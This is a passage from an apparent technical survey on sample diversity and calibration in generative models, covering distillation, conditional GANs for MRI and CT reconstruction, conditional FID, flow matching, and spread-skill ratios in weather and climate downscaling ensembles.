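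In a controlled comparison of distillation losses, *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) found that students trained with adversarial or distribution-matching losses lost variety, while a student trained with a consistency loss, which ties its outputs to the teacher's denoising paths, kept it. Distribution matching usually minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of student to teacher density over the student's own samples. This barely penalises missing images, since a student that never produces the rarest 1% of the teacher's images but is otherwise correct has a divergence of only $\log(1/0.99)\approx0.01$. One common method adds a critic to counteract the loss of variety, but according to *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) that brings back the instability of adversarial training.

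Several fixes change the first denoising step, which largely determines how much the images will differ. Gandikota and Bau run this step with the slower teacher model. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) trains the student's first step on a target from the teacher and prevents the distribution-matching loss from updating it. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) adds a small correction to the first step of an already distilled student. The correction was trained on 8,000 pairs of prompts and noise, and it raised diversity by 48%, measured by distances between image features.

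Unlike the image translation studies, these methods provide a reference value for the student's diversity, because the teacher can generate any number of images for one prompt. The teacher's own images may vary too little, however. When developers fine-tune a model to increase a reward, they can likewise compare its diversity with that of the original model. *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (2026) reports an LPIPS diversity of 0.652 before such tuning and 0.414 after its most aggressive form. Mixing in some of the original distribution raised it to 0.580.

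Pairwise terms are still used, but they are more balanced than in 2019. In *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026), training moves each generated image towards real images and away from other generated ones. *Drifting Field Policy* (2026) describes this repulsion as a way to prevent mode collapse. The two forces cancel when the generated and real distributions match, so the repulsion, unlike the ratio penalties, needs no hand-tuned weight. *Inductive Moment Matching* (2025) and *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) use maximum mean discrepancy, which has a similar balance and is closely related to the kernel score. For text prompts, the latter paper compares the joint distribution of images and captions, so a caption with only one image still depends on similar captions for variety.

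Other methods push samples apart only when generating images, by adjusting the starting noise. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* does this with a contrastive loss. In its 2025 experiments, simply increasing the noise variance did not help. Rewarding the distances between pairs can also produce clumps. For example, the pairwise distances among four numbers between 0 and 1 add up to 4 when two numbers are at each end, but only 3.33 when the numbers are evenly spaced. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) instead maximises the determinant of a matrix of similarities, which is zero whenever two samples coincide, and limits how far the samples may move from where they started. *TWIST* (2026) argues that repulsion does not guarantee meaningful variation. It trains a small network to rotate the starting noise, guided by the spread of the teacher's images.

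## Experiments on image reconstruction from incomplete measurements

The image translation studies mostly treated more variety as better. When a scanner has collected too little data to determine an image, the amount of variety among the reconstructions has to be right, because a doctor may use it to judge whether a feature is real. In reconstruction experiments, researchers can also check the total spread simply, using only one true image per scan.

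### Many images for one scan

An MRI scanner measures the spatial frequencies of an image, from broad shapes to fine detail. Measuring all of them is slow, so researchers try to reconstruct the image from a quarter of them (fourfold acceleration) or an eighth (eightfold). Many images match the measured frequencies but differ in the others. The condition $x$ is the incomplete scan, and the output $y$ is the complete image. Researchers in this field call the conditional distribution the posterior, and drawing images from it posterior sampling.

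The measured frequencies need no guessing. If $A$ is the operation that keeps only the measured part of an image and $A^+$ is its pseudo-inverse, one can replace the network's raw output $\hat y$ with

$$(I-A^+A)\,\hat y+A^+x.$$

The data-consistency step takes the measured part from the scan and only the missing part from the network. It prevents samples from contradicting the scan, but a collapsed generator still fills in the missing part the same way every time. The step also copies any measurement noise into every sample, so Bendel and colleagues recommend it only when noise is low.

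Radiologists often need a probability, such as the chance that a tumour is present. If a classifier gives the right probability for complete images, averaging its outputs over samples from the correct distribution gives the right probability for the incomplete scan. Applying the classifier to a single averaged image generally gives the wrong one. Suppose a spot counts as real if its contrast exceeds 10 units, and the scan leaves the contrast uncertain, with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 4. The correct probability is 69%. Samples with half the correct standard deviation give 84%, and a collapsed generator gives 100%.

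### A critic that compares two samples

In *Deep Bayesian Inversion*, Adler and Öktem (2018) trained an ordinary conditional Wasserstein GAN on CT scans at 2% of the normal X-ray dose. Its samples were practically identical. The average of many samples was as noisy as a single one, and the standard deviations were far too small.

Their remedy was a critic that receives two images for the same condition. Either both images come from the generator, or one is the real image and the other is generated, in random order. With $y_1=G(x,z_1)$ and $y_2=G(x,z_2)$, the critic maximises

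$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12D(y,y_2,x)+\tfrac12D(y_1,y,x)-D(y_1,y_2,x)\Big],$$

and the generator minimises it. A collapsed generator always produces identical pairs, which the critic can recognise without knowing the true distribution.

Adler and Öktem prove that this loss has the same solution as the ordinary one. The first image in each pair is enough to show this. It is always generated in one kind of pair and real half of the time in the other, so the two kinds can have the same distribution only if generated and real images do. But the same argument applies to a training set with one image per scan, where the "real" distribution for each scan is a single point. An unrestricted critic of pairs would therefore still favour memorisation, and any protection against it has to come from the limits of the networks used in practice.

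The comparison encourages a spread-skill ratio of 1, where the samples' variance equals the squared error of their mean. At that ratio, a simplified critic that used only the squared distance between the two images could no longer tell the pairs apart.

Adler and Öktem trained on 6,498 image slices from nine patients and tested on a tenth. They drew 1,000 samples for one slice of the tenth patient's scan in 40 seconds. The standard deviation was highest around the edges of high-contrast objects. Some samples showed bright blood vessels in the liver that were not there, because some training patients had received a contrast agent. The standard deviation was also high in these places, as it should be.

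They then tested whether a dark spot in the liver, a possible tumour, was real. The spot counted as real if it differed from the surrounding tissue by more than 10 Hounsfield units, the standard scale of CT brightness. More than 95% of the samples exceeded this threshold, and the normal-dose image confirmed the spot. One correct result is weak evidence of calibration, since a collapsed generator that happened to show the spot would have shown it in 100% of samples.

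As a second check, Adler and Öktem trained one network to predict the mean image and another to predict the squared error of that mean at each pixel. The resulting standard deviations looked much like those of the samples, though they concede that the two methods might share a bias. Memorisation could cause such a bias, because the second network learned from the first network's errors on the first network's own training data, and overfitting would make those errors too small.

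They also report that training the GAN took a lot of fine tuning and "tricks". *The efficacy and generalizability of conditional GANs for posterior inference* (2022) kept the general structure of their generator but used a much simpler critic and fed the noise into the network at several scales.

### Squared error on an average of eight samples

*High Perceptual Quality Image Denoising with a Posterior Sampling CGAN* (Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues, 2021) kept the ordinary critic and added the squared error of the average of eight samples to the loss. The researchers reasoned that correct samples must average to the true conditional mean, so a penalty on the average should not restrict the individual samples. But with only eight samples, the added term still encourages collapse.

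In their own experiments, which removed heavy noise from small face photographs, the samples did not collapse and differed in details such as wrinkles, hair and eyes. They measured accuracy by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which halving the squared error adds 3 decibels (dB). Averaging 64 samples raised the PSNR by 2.3 to 2.5 dB at the three noise levels. It would add nothing if the samples were identical and 2.9 dB if they followed the correct distribution. By the calculation in the next subsection, the measured gains correspond to spread-skill ratios between 0.84 and 0.89.

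For comparison, Ohayon and colleagues trained a variant of the Latent Adversarial Generator, an earlier method that penalises the distance between the real image and the sample generated from zero noise. Averaging the variant's samples had only a mild effect on the PSNR, which they did not explain. The reason may be that the samples barely differ. Because the network is continuous, penalising the zero-noise sample also keeps samples from noise near zero close to the real image.

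### The averaging ratio and the self-tuning weight

For their regularised conditional GAN, Bendel and colleagues tune the weight of the standard-deviation reward during training, with a test on validation images.

Let $e_P$ be the expected squared error of an average of $P$ samples. If the samples are correct and the true variance is $\sigma^2$, then $e_P=\sigma^2(1+1/P)$, and so

$$\frac{e_1}{e_P}=\frac{2P}{P+1}.$$

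Averaging eight correct samples should reduce the squared error by a factor of 1.78, or 2.50 dB. Bendel and colleagues measure this reduction on the validation images after each pass through the training data. A reduction of less than 2.50 dB means the samples are too alike, so they raise the weight in proportion to the shortfall, and they lower it if the reduction is greater than 2.50 dB.

This rule is equivalent to a familiar one. For any generator, let $v$ be the variance of its samples and $E$ the squared error of its mean, including the unavoidable part $\sigma^2$. Then $e_P=E+v/P$, and the ratio $e_1/e_P$ equals $2P/(P+1)$ exactly when $v=E$. The self-tuning rule therefore sets the spread-skill ratio to 1 on held-out data. The same relation converts a reported gain from averaging into a spread-skill ratio. If averaging $P$ samples divides the squared error by $g$,

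$$\text{spread-skill ratio}=\sqrt{\frac{g-1}{1-g/P}}.$$

The rule's main strength is that it uses held-out images. A generator that had memorised its training images would give nearly identical samples for a new scan, and the rule would raise the weight. The rule's weakness, as with any use of the spread-skill ratio, is that it widens the samples to compensate for a biased mean. It also adjusts a single weight for all scans and all parts of the image.

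### The fastMRI comparison

Bendel and colleagues tested the method on brain scans from fastMRI, a public dataset of complete MRI measurements. They deleted three quarters or seven eighths of the frequencies and used the complete image as the truth. They used 12,200 images for training, 784 for validation and 2,376 for testing. Each image was 384 pixels square and recorded by several receiver coils.

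The three GANs had the same generator, with 87 million weights, and nearly the same critic. The authors also tested a Langevin sampler, a slower method related to diffusion models that turns noise into an image through many small steps. It took 14 minutes to produce four samples, about 3,800 times as long as the GANs, so the authors ran it on only 72 test images. They also included E2E-VarNet, a network that returns a single estimate.

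The table gives each method's gain from averaging 32 samples and, in brackets, the spread-skill ratio that this gain implies. The ratios are approximate because the reported PSNR values are averages over images. The last column gives the samples' standard deviation at fourfold acceleration, in the units of the scan.

| Method | Gain, fourfold | Gain, eightfold | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
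| Correct samples | 2.88 dB (1) | 2.88 dB (1) | unknown |
| Adler and Öktem's GAN | 2.19 dB (0.83) | 2.20 dB (0.83) | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ohayon and colleagues' GAN | 0.03 dB (0.08) | 0.03 dB (0.08) | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Regularised GAN | 2.59 dB (0.93) | 3.10 dB (1.05) | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Langevin sampler | 2.23 dB (0.84) | 1.73 dB (0.72) | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The GAN trained with squared error on eight-sample averages collapsed almost completely. This agrees with the mathematical analysis but not with the denoising results of Ohayon and colleagues. The balance between the two parts of the loss may explain the disagreement, since the analysis predicts collapse only when squared error sufficiently outweighs the critic. Bendel and colleagues reduced the critic's weight from 0.001 to 0.00001 because their critic produced larger values, and a different weight might have preserved some spread. The denoising network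 also received fresh noise on each photograph at every training step, which makes individual pairs harder to memorise.

Adler and Öktem's critic prevented collapse about as well as the standard-deviation reward did. At fourfold acceleration, the two methods' samples had almost the same standard deviation. The regularised GAN had the better spread-skill ratio mainly because its mean was more accurate. Its 32-sample average had a PSNR of 39.55 dB, compared with 37.82 dB for Adler and Öktem's method. Their loss has no term that compares the mean directly with the real image. Their method also produced visible stripes at eightfold acceleration.

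The E2E-VarNet results show the weakness of the self-tuning rule, which compensates for an inaccurate mean with extra spread. The true conditional mean has the lowest possible expected squared error, and that error equals the true variance, so E2E-VarNet's squared error is an upper limit on the true variance. At eightfold acceleration, the variance of the regularised GAN's samples was about 1.4 times this limit, so their standard deviation was at least 17% too large on average. The GAN's 32-sample average also had 28% more squared error than E2E-VarNet's single estimate. The GAN's spread-skill ratio was still almost perfect, at 1.05, even though its mean was too inaccurate and its samples were too widely spread.

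### What conditional FID measures

The main score in these papers is the conditional Fréchet inception distance (CFID). Unlike ordinary FID, which pools images over all inputs, it is meant to compare conditional distributions. A pretrained network converts the real image, the sample and the condition into lists of features. CFID then treats the image features as Gaussian given those of the condition:

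$$\text{CFID}=\mathbb{E}_x\|\mu_x-\mu^G_x\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma+\Sigma_G-2\big(\Sigma^{1/2}\Sigma_G\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The first part of CFID compares the conditional means of the real and generated features, and the second compares their covariances. For a single feature, the second part is the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A lower CFID is better. On the 2,376 test images at fourfold acceleration, CFID was 1.54 for the regularised GAN, 3.27 for the collapsed GAN and 4.27 for Adler and Öktem's GAN.

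CFID therefore ranked a generator with almost no spread above one with a spread-skill ratio of 0.83. This happens because CFID estimates the covariance by predicting the image features from the condition's features with a linear formula and pooling the remaining variation over all conditions. Any irregular dependence on the condition therefore counts as spread. The striped generator from the analysis of training losses ignores its noise and uses irrelevant detail in $x$ instead. It would get an almost perfect score if the features were the raw numbers.

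The separate parts of the score confirm this insensitivity. On the 72 images used for the Langevin sampler, the covariance part was 2.12 for both the collapsed and the regularised GAN at fourfold acceleration, although their standard deviations differed by a factor of about 50. The covariance part is unreliable for so few images. On all 14,576 images, it was 0.66 for the collapsed GAN and 0.43 for the regularised one. The mean part was 2.29 and 0.86 respectively, so it accounts for most of the regularised GAN's advantage.

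That larger calculation also included the 12,200 training images. A generator that had memorised them would score perfectly on those images, so a low value on the full dataset cannot rule out memorisation. The 2,376 test images are therefore better evidence, although Bendel and colleagues used the larger set to reduce the error from small samples.

### Filling in missing parts of faces

Bendel and colleagues also removed a central square, covering a quarter of the image, from photographs of celebrity faces. They compared their method with CoModGAN and a score-based diffusion model. CoModGAN uses the same networks but replaces the regulariser with a critic that compares batches of images.

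The regularised GAN had a CFID of 4.69, the diffusion model 5.11 and CoModGAN 5.29. These figures again include the training images, which are 27,000 of the 30,000 used. The diffusion model had the lowest covariance part of the CFID, 4.21 against 4.45 for the regularised GAN, but its mean was less accurate. The experiment therefore supports the regulariser as an improvement to this GAN, but does not show that the regularised GAN's spread was better than the diffusion model's. The GANs generated 128 samples in 0.2 seconds, compared with 48 minutes for the diffusion model.

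These results do not include averaging gains, which would be useful here because the faces that could fill a missing square vary much more than the brain images that are consistent with a fourfold-accelerated scan. The examples do show some variety, such as different eye shapes for the same photograph.

### Matching the main directions of variation

The self-tuning rule controls how much the samples vary in total, but not which features vary. In *pcaGAN*, Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter (2024) extended the method to the principal components of the conditional covariance, which are the patterns of pixel changes that account for most of the differences between samples. In images of a face, one such pattern might be the mouth opening or closing.

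Training begins with the regularised GAN's loss alone, so that the mean can settle. Two further terms follow later:

- The first finds the $K$ main directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$ among a set of samples for one condition and rewards the generator if the real image differs from the samples' mean $\bar y$ along these directions. The reward is the sum of $(v_k^\top(y-\bar y))^2$. Averaged over many cases, it is largest when the $v_k$ are the true principal directions.
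- The second adjusts the variance along each direction towards an estimate of the true variance. With only one real image per condition, this estimate combines the real image's deviation with those of the generated samples.

The calculation treats $\bar y$ as fixed because the generator could otherwise increase the reward by moving its mean away from the real image. Each update uses ten samples per direction, so with $K=1$ the variance estimate averages eleven squared deviations, only one of which comes from a real image. To save time, training includes the two terms only once every 100 steps.

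One experiment used Gaussian vectors with 10 to 100 components and hid every second one, so the exact conditional distribution could be calculated from a formula. pcaGAN came closer to this distribution than the regularised GAN at every size, and it also beat a network designed to predict principal components directly. But the generator summed the outputs of one layer applied to the condition and another applied to the noise, so its spread was the same for every condition. This suits Gaussian data, whose conditional covariance is constant. The experiment confirms that pcaGAN's added terms can find the right directions, but it does not test whether a large network memorises or whether it adapts its spread to the condition.

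The researchers tested the directions more directly on noisy images of handwritten digits. They subtracted from each error the part that lay along the five main directions in which the samples varied. This reduced the error from 4.04 to 3.41 for the regularised GAN and from 4.02 to 3.25 for pcaGAN with $K=10$. pcaGAN's extra terms therefore hardly changed the accuracy of the mean, but they aligned the samples better with the actual errors.

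On MRI, pcaGAN could match only one direction because each multicoil image has 2.4 million values and the samples needed for more directions did not fit in memory. Its 32-sample average improved on the regularised GAN's by 0.22 dB at fourfold acceleration and 0.52 dB at eightfold, or 5% and 11% less squared error.

The total spread of pcaGAN's samples was further from ideal than the regularised GAN's at fourfold acceleration, but slightly closer at eightfold. Averaging 32 samples should ideally gain 2.88 dB. At fourfold acceleration, pcaGAN gained 2.45 dB and the regularised GAN 2.59 dB. At eightfold, they gained 2.66 dB and 3.10 dB. pcaGAN's gains correspond to spread-skill ratios of 0.90 at fourfold and 0.95 at eightfold. At eightfold, the variance of pcaGAN's samples was also about equal to E2E-VarNet's squared error, whereas the regularised GAN's variance had clearly exceeded it.

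The comparison with diffusion samplers used face photographs with large random areas missing. The researchers trained the GANs on 45,000 photographs and tested all methods on 20,000 others.

| Method | CFID | Time for 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| pcaGAN | 7.08 | 0.3 s |
| DPS (diffusion, 1,000 steps) | 7.26 | 14 min |
| Regularised GAN | 7.51 | 0.3 s |
| CoModGAN | 7.85 | 0.3 s |
| DDNM (diffusion, 100 steps) | 11.30 | 30 s |
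| DDRM (diffusion, 20 steps) | 13.17 | 5 s |
| Ohayon and colleagues' GAN | 18.44 | 0.3 s |

pcaGAN's advantage over its predecessor is 6%, and over the best diffusion sampler only 2.5%. The calculation used one sample per photograph, so it could not distinguish real variation between samples from an irregular dependence on the condition. The difference in speed is much clearer than the difference in quality.

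In the pcaGAN paper, Bendel and colleagues also mention a 2023 study by Man and colleagues, who used squared error and a variance reward to train a GAN to decode JPEG images. Bendel and colleagues describe this combination as effective, although they had rejected it in their earlier paper. The GAN's critic may have supplied the target for the spread that the combination lacks on its own.

### Checks that a radiologist would need

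Nobody knows the true conditional distribution for a real MRI scan, so all checks must pool many scans. The averaging ratio also sums the variance over all pixels. Suppose a small region with a possible tumour accounts for 1% of the true variance, and a generator produces no variation there but is otherwise correct. Averaging 32 samples would then gain 2.86 dB instead of 2.88 dB, a difference nobody would notice.

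Checks used in weather forecasting would suit these data well. With 32 samples and one complete image per scan, one can count how often a pixel's true brightness falls outside the range of the samples, which should happen in 6% of cases. Repeating the count for the average brightness of small regions would test whether neighbouring pixels vary together correctly. The MRI comparisons focus mainly on image quality and CFID instead, so they do not show whether a stated 95% interval would contain the truth 95% of the time.

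CFID uses features from networks trained on everyday photographs. Some studies found that scores based on such features agree well with radiologists' ratings, and *pcaGAN* cites one in which networks trained on MRI images did about equally well. But Bendel and colleagues warn that the features may discard details that matter for diagnosis. They call for a study in which radiologists look for actual disease, and acknowledge that their images at eightfold acceleration fall below clinical standards. They also doubt that a map of standard deviations would help radiologists much. A probability for a specific finding, as in the liver example, might be more useful, but its calibration would need testing on many patients.

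### Flow matching and problems with a computable answer

The diffusion samplers in these comparisons needed between 20 and 1,000 steps per image, though newer methods need considerably fewer. Flow matching is also strongly competitive on accuracy. *Flow Matching for Fast Posterior Sampling in Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Blechschmidt, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 comparison in which Krüger and colleagues called flow matching the "clear winner" over GANs and invertible neural networks.

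Their own experiments concern problems governed by known equations, such as electrical impedance tomography, which infers the conductivity inside a body from electrical measurements at its surface. For most of these problems, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) provides a reference. MCMC proposes candidates one at a time and accepts or rejects each according to how well it fits the data and the assumed prior distribution. Given enough time, its samples follow the correct conditional distribution, but it must start again for every new measurement.

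Blechschmidt and colleagues also use the accept-or-reject step to check and correct the flow's samples. A flow assigns a computable probability density $q(y)$ to each of its samples. If $\pi(y)$ is the correct density, the procedure replaces the current sample $y$ with a new one $y'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{\pi(y')\,q(y)}{\pi(y)\,q(y')}\right).$$

If the flow is exact, the acceptance probability is always 1. Frequent rejections indicate that the two distributions differ, and the researchers use them to estimate bounds on the distance between the distributions. Continuing the procedure also removes the flow's error in the long run. The procedure uses only ratios of $\pi$, so it does not need the normalising constant.

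The flow closely reproduced the MCMC means and credible bands while solving the underlying equations far fewer times. It was less accurate when the measurements left little uncertainty, and when they were unusual under the prior, because the training examples then include few similar cases. Unusual measurements could be a particular concern in medicine, where a rare disease may produce such a scan.

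The density check does not transfer directly to the brain scans. The physics of the scanner gives the probability of a measurement for a given image, but there is no formula for the probability of a given brain image. Simulations can also produce as many training pairs as computing resources allow, whereas fastMRI has a fixed number of patients, so memorisation remains a risk there.

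## Weather and climate ensembles checked against observations

Weather forecasting is a strict test of predictive spread because a weather service observes a new outcome every day and can count, over thousands of cases, how often its predictions held. Forecasters have long done this for ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting point or in the model's random terms. A generator's samples for one condition also form an ensemble, so the same checks apply.

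Counting every pair of prediction and outcome overstates the amount of independent evidence. Sagna and colleagues tested their rainfall generator on 612 days and 64,600 grid cells, or about 40 million pairs. But one storm covers many cells, so the evidence is closer to hundreds of independent cases than to millions. The observations also vary in quality. Some studies use rain gauges and radar, and others use a satellite estimate or a reanalysis (a reconstruction that combines a weather model with measurements). If a generator is trained and tested on the same satellite product, it learns that product's errors and the test cannot detect them.

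Many of these studies concern downscaling, estimating a detailed field from a coarse one. When the coarse field comes from a reanalysis, the large-scale weather is roughly known and most of the uncertainty is in the detail. A forecast adds uncertainty about the large-scale weather, and a single coarse field does not show how much.

### A rainfall GAN that kept its spread

The West African model works in two stages. A first network gives a central estimate of the day's rain, and its weights then stay fixed. The generator takes the same inputs as the first network, along with this estimate and noise, and adds a correction on a logarithmic scale. The critic scores these corrections in patches of 70 by 70 cells, about 780 km across.

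The loss has no term that rewards differences between samples. Its squared-error term adds a penalty equal to an eighth of the variance between samples, and has 100 times the weight of the adversarial term. If the output were a single Gaussian number, the earlier calculation shows that these weights would cause near-total collapse, with a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 1. However, the spread-skill ratio at single grid cells was 0.92.

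The two terms use different scales, which may explain much of this. The squared error is an average over cells, while a Wasserstein critic measures the distance between whole fields, which grows with the number of cells. Suppose the samples have the right mean and shape, but their deviations from the mean are $s$ times as large as they should be. If there are $d$ cells, each with a true standard deviation of $\sigma$, the two terms add up to about

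$$0.01\,(1-s)\,\sigma\sqrt d+\frac{\sigma^2s^2}{8}\qquad(s\le1).$$

With $d=64{,}600$ and $\sigma=1$, the critic's term has a slope of $-2.5$, and the squared error has a slope of 0.25 at $s=1$. The critic's term therefore dominates despite its small weight. The real margin is smaller because the squared error weights land cells eight times as heavily as ocean cells.

This calculation assumes that the critic has learned the full conditional distribution, although each training day has only one rainfall field. The amount of data may have prevented memorisation. The 2,907 training days contain 188 million rainfall values, about 26 for each of the generator's 7.2 million weights. The large GAN that collapsed on simulated tabular data had over 1,000 weights per training outcome. The rainfall generator also applies the same weights at every location, which makes it harder to store a separate map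 for each day. Finally, the weather inputs are smooth and the critic favours small, irregular storms, so the generator can use the noise to add that detail.

Sagna and colleagues did not test these explanations. They describe the calibration as a property of the trained model and say the loss does not guarantee it. They trained the GAN only once, so a second run might give different results.

The ratio of 0.76 for boxes of 2° by 2° indicates that the missing spread was at large scales. Sagna and colleagues also compared the differences between two samples with the differences between a sample and the satellite data. The two sets of differences should be equally strong at every scale. At wavelengths from 25 to 300 km, the differences between samples had 92% to 115% of the expected power, but at 1,000 km they had only 62%. The critic's patches are too small to contain a full wave of that length,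 which may be why the critic did not correct the shortfall.

Bias partly explains the low ratio for boxes. The samples were too dry along the western coast and too wet inland of the Guinean coast. Averaging over a box partly cancels random errors but not a regional bias, so bias makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

In rainy cases, the observation also fell outside the range of the ten samples more often than the ratio of 0.92 explains. This happened in 27% of cases instead of 18%, whereas unbiased Gaussian forecasts with that ratio would miss about 21%. The ratio averages squared amounts, so heavy rain dominates it, while the count gives every case equal weight. The samples may therefore have varied enough in heavy rain and too little in light rain. A general wet or dry bias is not the cause, because the misses were almost evenly split, with 14% above all the samples and 13% below.

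Sagna and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Rampal and colleagues in which a GAN with nearly the same loss was slightly under-dispersed, and diffusion and flow-matching models were better calibrated. Other recent studies found that some diffusion models had much less spread than this GAN.

### Diffusion models with too little spread

In *High-Resolution Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator Using Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution*, Guan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) refined global fields from a grid of about 300 km to one of 28 km. They compared two diffusion methods, with 16 samples each. One is a conditional model trained on pairs of coarse and fine fields. The other, posterior sampling, uses a model trained only on fine fields and steers each sample towards the coarse field during generation. They tested both methods on coarsened reanalysis data and on the output of LUCIE,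 a neural network that imitates a climate model. The table gives the spread-skill ratios.

| Variable | Conditional model, reanalysis input | Posterior sampling, reanalysis input | Conditional model, LUCIE input | Posterior sampling, LUCIE input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.556 | 0.599 | 0.700 | 0.108 |
| West–east wind | 0.648 | 0.703 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| South–north wind | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.473 | 0.274 |
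| Rainfall | 0.239 | 0.302 | 0.583 | 0.418 |

The lowest values, 0.108 and 0.229, probably reflect long-term averaging and LUCIE's biases rather than near-collapse. LUCIE simulates a plausible climate but cannot predict the weather on a given date. The south–north wind at a typical place varies over time with a standard deviation of about 11 m/s, so even an ideal forecast without date-specific information would have a CRPS of about 6 m/s. The conditional model's reported CRPS with LUCIE input was 0.47 m/s, so these scores almost certainly compare long-term averages. Averaging over years removes most of the variation between samples but leaves LUCIE's biases, which all the samples share.

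The ratios with reanalysis input are better evidence about the diffusion models. If the errors are Gaussian, a ratio of 0.6 means that nominal 95% intervals cover about 76% of outcomes. The shortfall for rainfall was much larger. Memorising one outcome per condition cannot explain the result for posterior sampling, because that model was trained without conditions. Its spread depends on how much error the user assumes in the coarse field, since a small assumed error pulls every sample towards the same coarse values. Guan and colleagues did not vary this setting systematically, and they conclude that neither method is well calibrated as configured.

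In *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, Lima, Koukoula and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, because their inputs were forecasts made one to three weeks ahead. They trained a diffusion model on summer rainfall over Switzerland, measured by gauges and radar. To downscale a forecast, they added enough noise to hide all detail smaller than about 200 km. The model then generated realistic detail at those scales, while larger patterns stayed close to the forecast.

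With 50 samples from a single forecast, the spread-skill ratios were between 0.03 and 0.22. The model cannot do much better here because it was trained without comparing forecasts with outcomes, so every sample keeps the forecast's large-scale rain, however unreliable that is three weeks ahead. When Lima and colleagues instead drew one sample from each of 50 different forecasts, the ratios were between 0.44 and 0.66. The 50 original forecasts had ratios between 0.31 and 0.45, so the added detail increased the spread. The CRPS hardly changed.

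These ratios do not establish that the 50-forecast ensemble is under-dispersed, because Lima and colleagues studied only two storms, chosen for their extreme rain. Even a well-calibrated forecast looks too narrow on days picked this way. If the true distribution is Gaussian and the forecast is perfect, the ratio on the wettest 1% of days is about 0.37. Only a test on days chosen without reference to the outcome could separate this effect from a real lack of spread.

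A physics-based regional model did better on one of the storms, with ratios of 0.98 and 1.04 at one and three weeks. However, it was so slow that Lima and colleagues ran it on only the driest, middle and wettest of the 50 forecasts. For Gaussian forecasts, choosing these three instead of three at random more than doubles the standard deviation, so ratios near 1 don't show good calibration.

### Why a two-stage generator learns residuals that are too small

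Many weather generators work in two stages. A predictor $\mu(x)$, trained by least squares, estimates the mean. A diffusion model trained on the residuals $r=y-\mu(x)$ then generates a random residual and adds it to that estimate. CorrDiff, a widely used downscaling model, works this way. Kim and colleagues cite reports of under-dispersion in such models for downscaling, sea ice and global weather, and trace part of it to the first stage.

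The mean predictor fits some of the randomness in the training outcomes, so its residuals are smaller on the training data than on new data. A diffusion model that learns these residuals perfectly will produce too little spread. If the mean predictor memorises the training set, the residuals are all zero and the diffusion model has no variation to learn.

Kim and colleagues prove that this happens on average even if nothing changes between training and use. They define the residual energy $M$ as the mean squared length of the residual, $\mathbb{E}\|r\|^2$, and write $M_{\text{in}}$ for the training data and $M_{\text{out}}$ for new data. The proof has three steps:

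1. Draw two independent training sets of the same size and fit a mean predictor to each by exact least squares.
2. On the first set, the predictor fitted to that set has an error no larger than the predictor fitted to the second set, because it minimises the error there.
3. Average over all possible pairs of sets. The error of the first predictor becomes the average $M_{\text{in}}$. The second predictor has never seen the first set, so its error becomes the average $M_{\text{out}}$.

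On average, $M_{\text{in}}$ is therefore at most $M_{\text{out}}$. Linear regression illustrates how large the gap can be. With $p$ Gaussian covariates, $n$ observations and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the averages are

$$M_{\text{in}}=\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac pn\Big),\qquad M_{\text{out}}=\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\Big).$$

With 100 observations and 50 covariates, the residual energy is $0.50\,\sigma^2$ on the training data and $2.02\,\sigma^2$ on new data.

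To connect this with the spread-skill ratio, let the generated residuals at condition $x$ have mean $\hat m(x)$ and total variance $\hat V(x)$, and let the real residuals on new data have mean $m(x)$ and variance $V(x)$. A sample is $\mu(x)$ plus a generated residual, so its variance is $\hat V(x)$. The error of the predicted mean is the real residual minus $\hat m(x)$. For unlimited samples, this gives

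$$\text{(spread-skill ratio)}^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\hat V}{\mathbb{E}\big[V+\|m-\hat m\|^2\big]}.$$

Suppose the second stage reproduces the training residuals exactly, and these average to zero at every condition. Then $\hat m=0$, the numerator equals $M_{\text{in}}$ and the denominator equals $M_{\text{out}}$, so

$$\text{spread-skill ratio}=\sqrt{\frac{M_{\text{in}}}{M_{\text{out}}}}.$$

In the regression example the ratio is 0.50, although the second stage has made no mistake.

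If the generated residuals do not average to zero, the sizes of the residuals are not enough to determine the ratio. Let $\hat M=\mathbb{E}[\hat V+\|\hat m\|^2]$ be the energy of the generated residuals. Subtracting the numerator of the squared ratio from its denominator gives

$$M_{\text{out}}-\hat M-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat m^\top(m-\hat m)\big].$$

The samples are too narrow whenever this expression is positive. The last term is zero if the second stage leaves the mean unchanged or corrects it perfectly. In either case, any shortfall in energy means the samples have too little spread. The last term can offset the shortfall only if the second stage moves the mean in the right direction but not far enough.

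Kim and colleagues measured the gap for wind over the northeastern United States. The input was ERA5 on a 21-by-21 grid, and the target was the analysis of HRRR, a regional weather model, on a grid eight times finer in each direction. The residual energy was 0.55 on the training data and 4.29 on new data. From these values, the simple formula predicts a ratio of 0.36, and CorrDiff's measured ratio was 0.32. The new data came from later years, so changes between years may have contributed to the gap, but the distribution of the predicted means hardly changed, which suggests overfitting.

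### Correcting the residuals by transport

The correction by Kim and colleagues, ReMatch, uses a calibration set that the mean predictor has not seen. Residuals from this set have a more realistic size, and ReMatch transfers them to the training examples:

- It summarises every residual and every coarse input by a few principal components.
- It computes a cost for pairing each training example with each calibration example. The cost is low when both their residuals and their coarse inputs are similar.
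- Optimal transport finds the cheapest overall pairing of the two sets.
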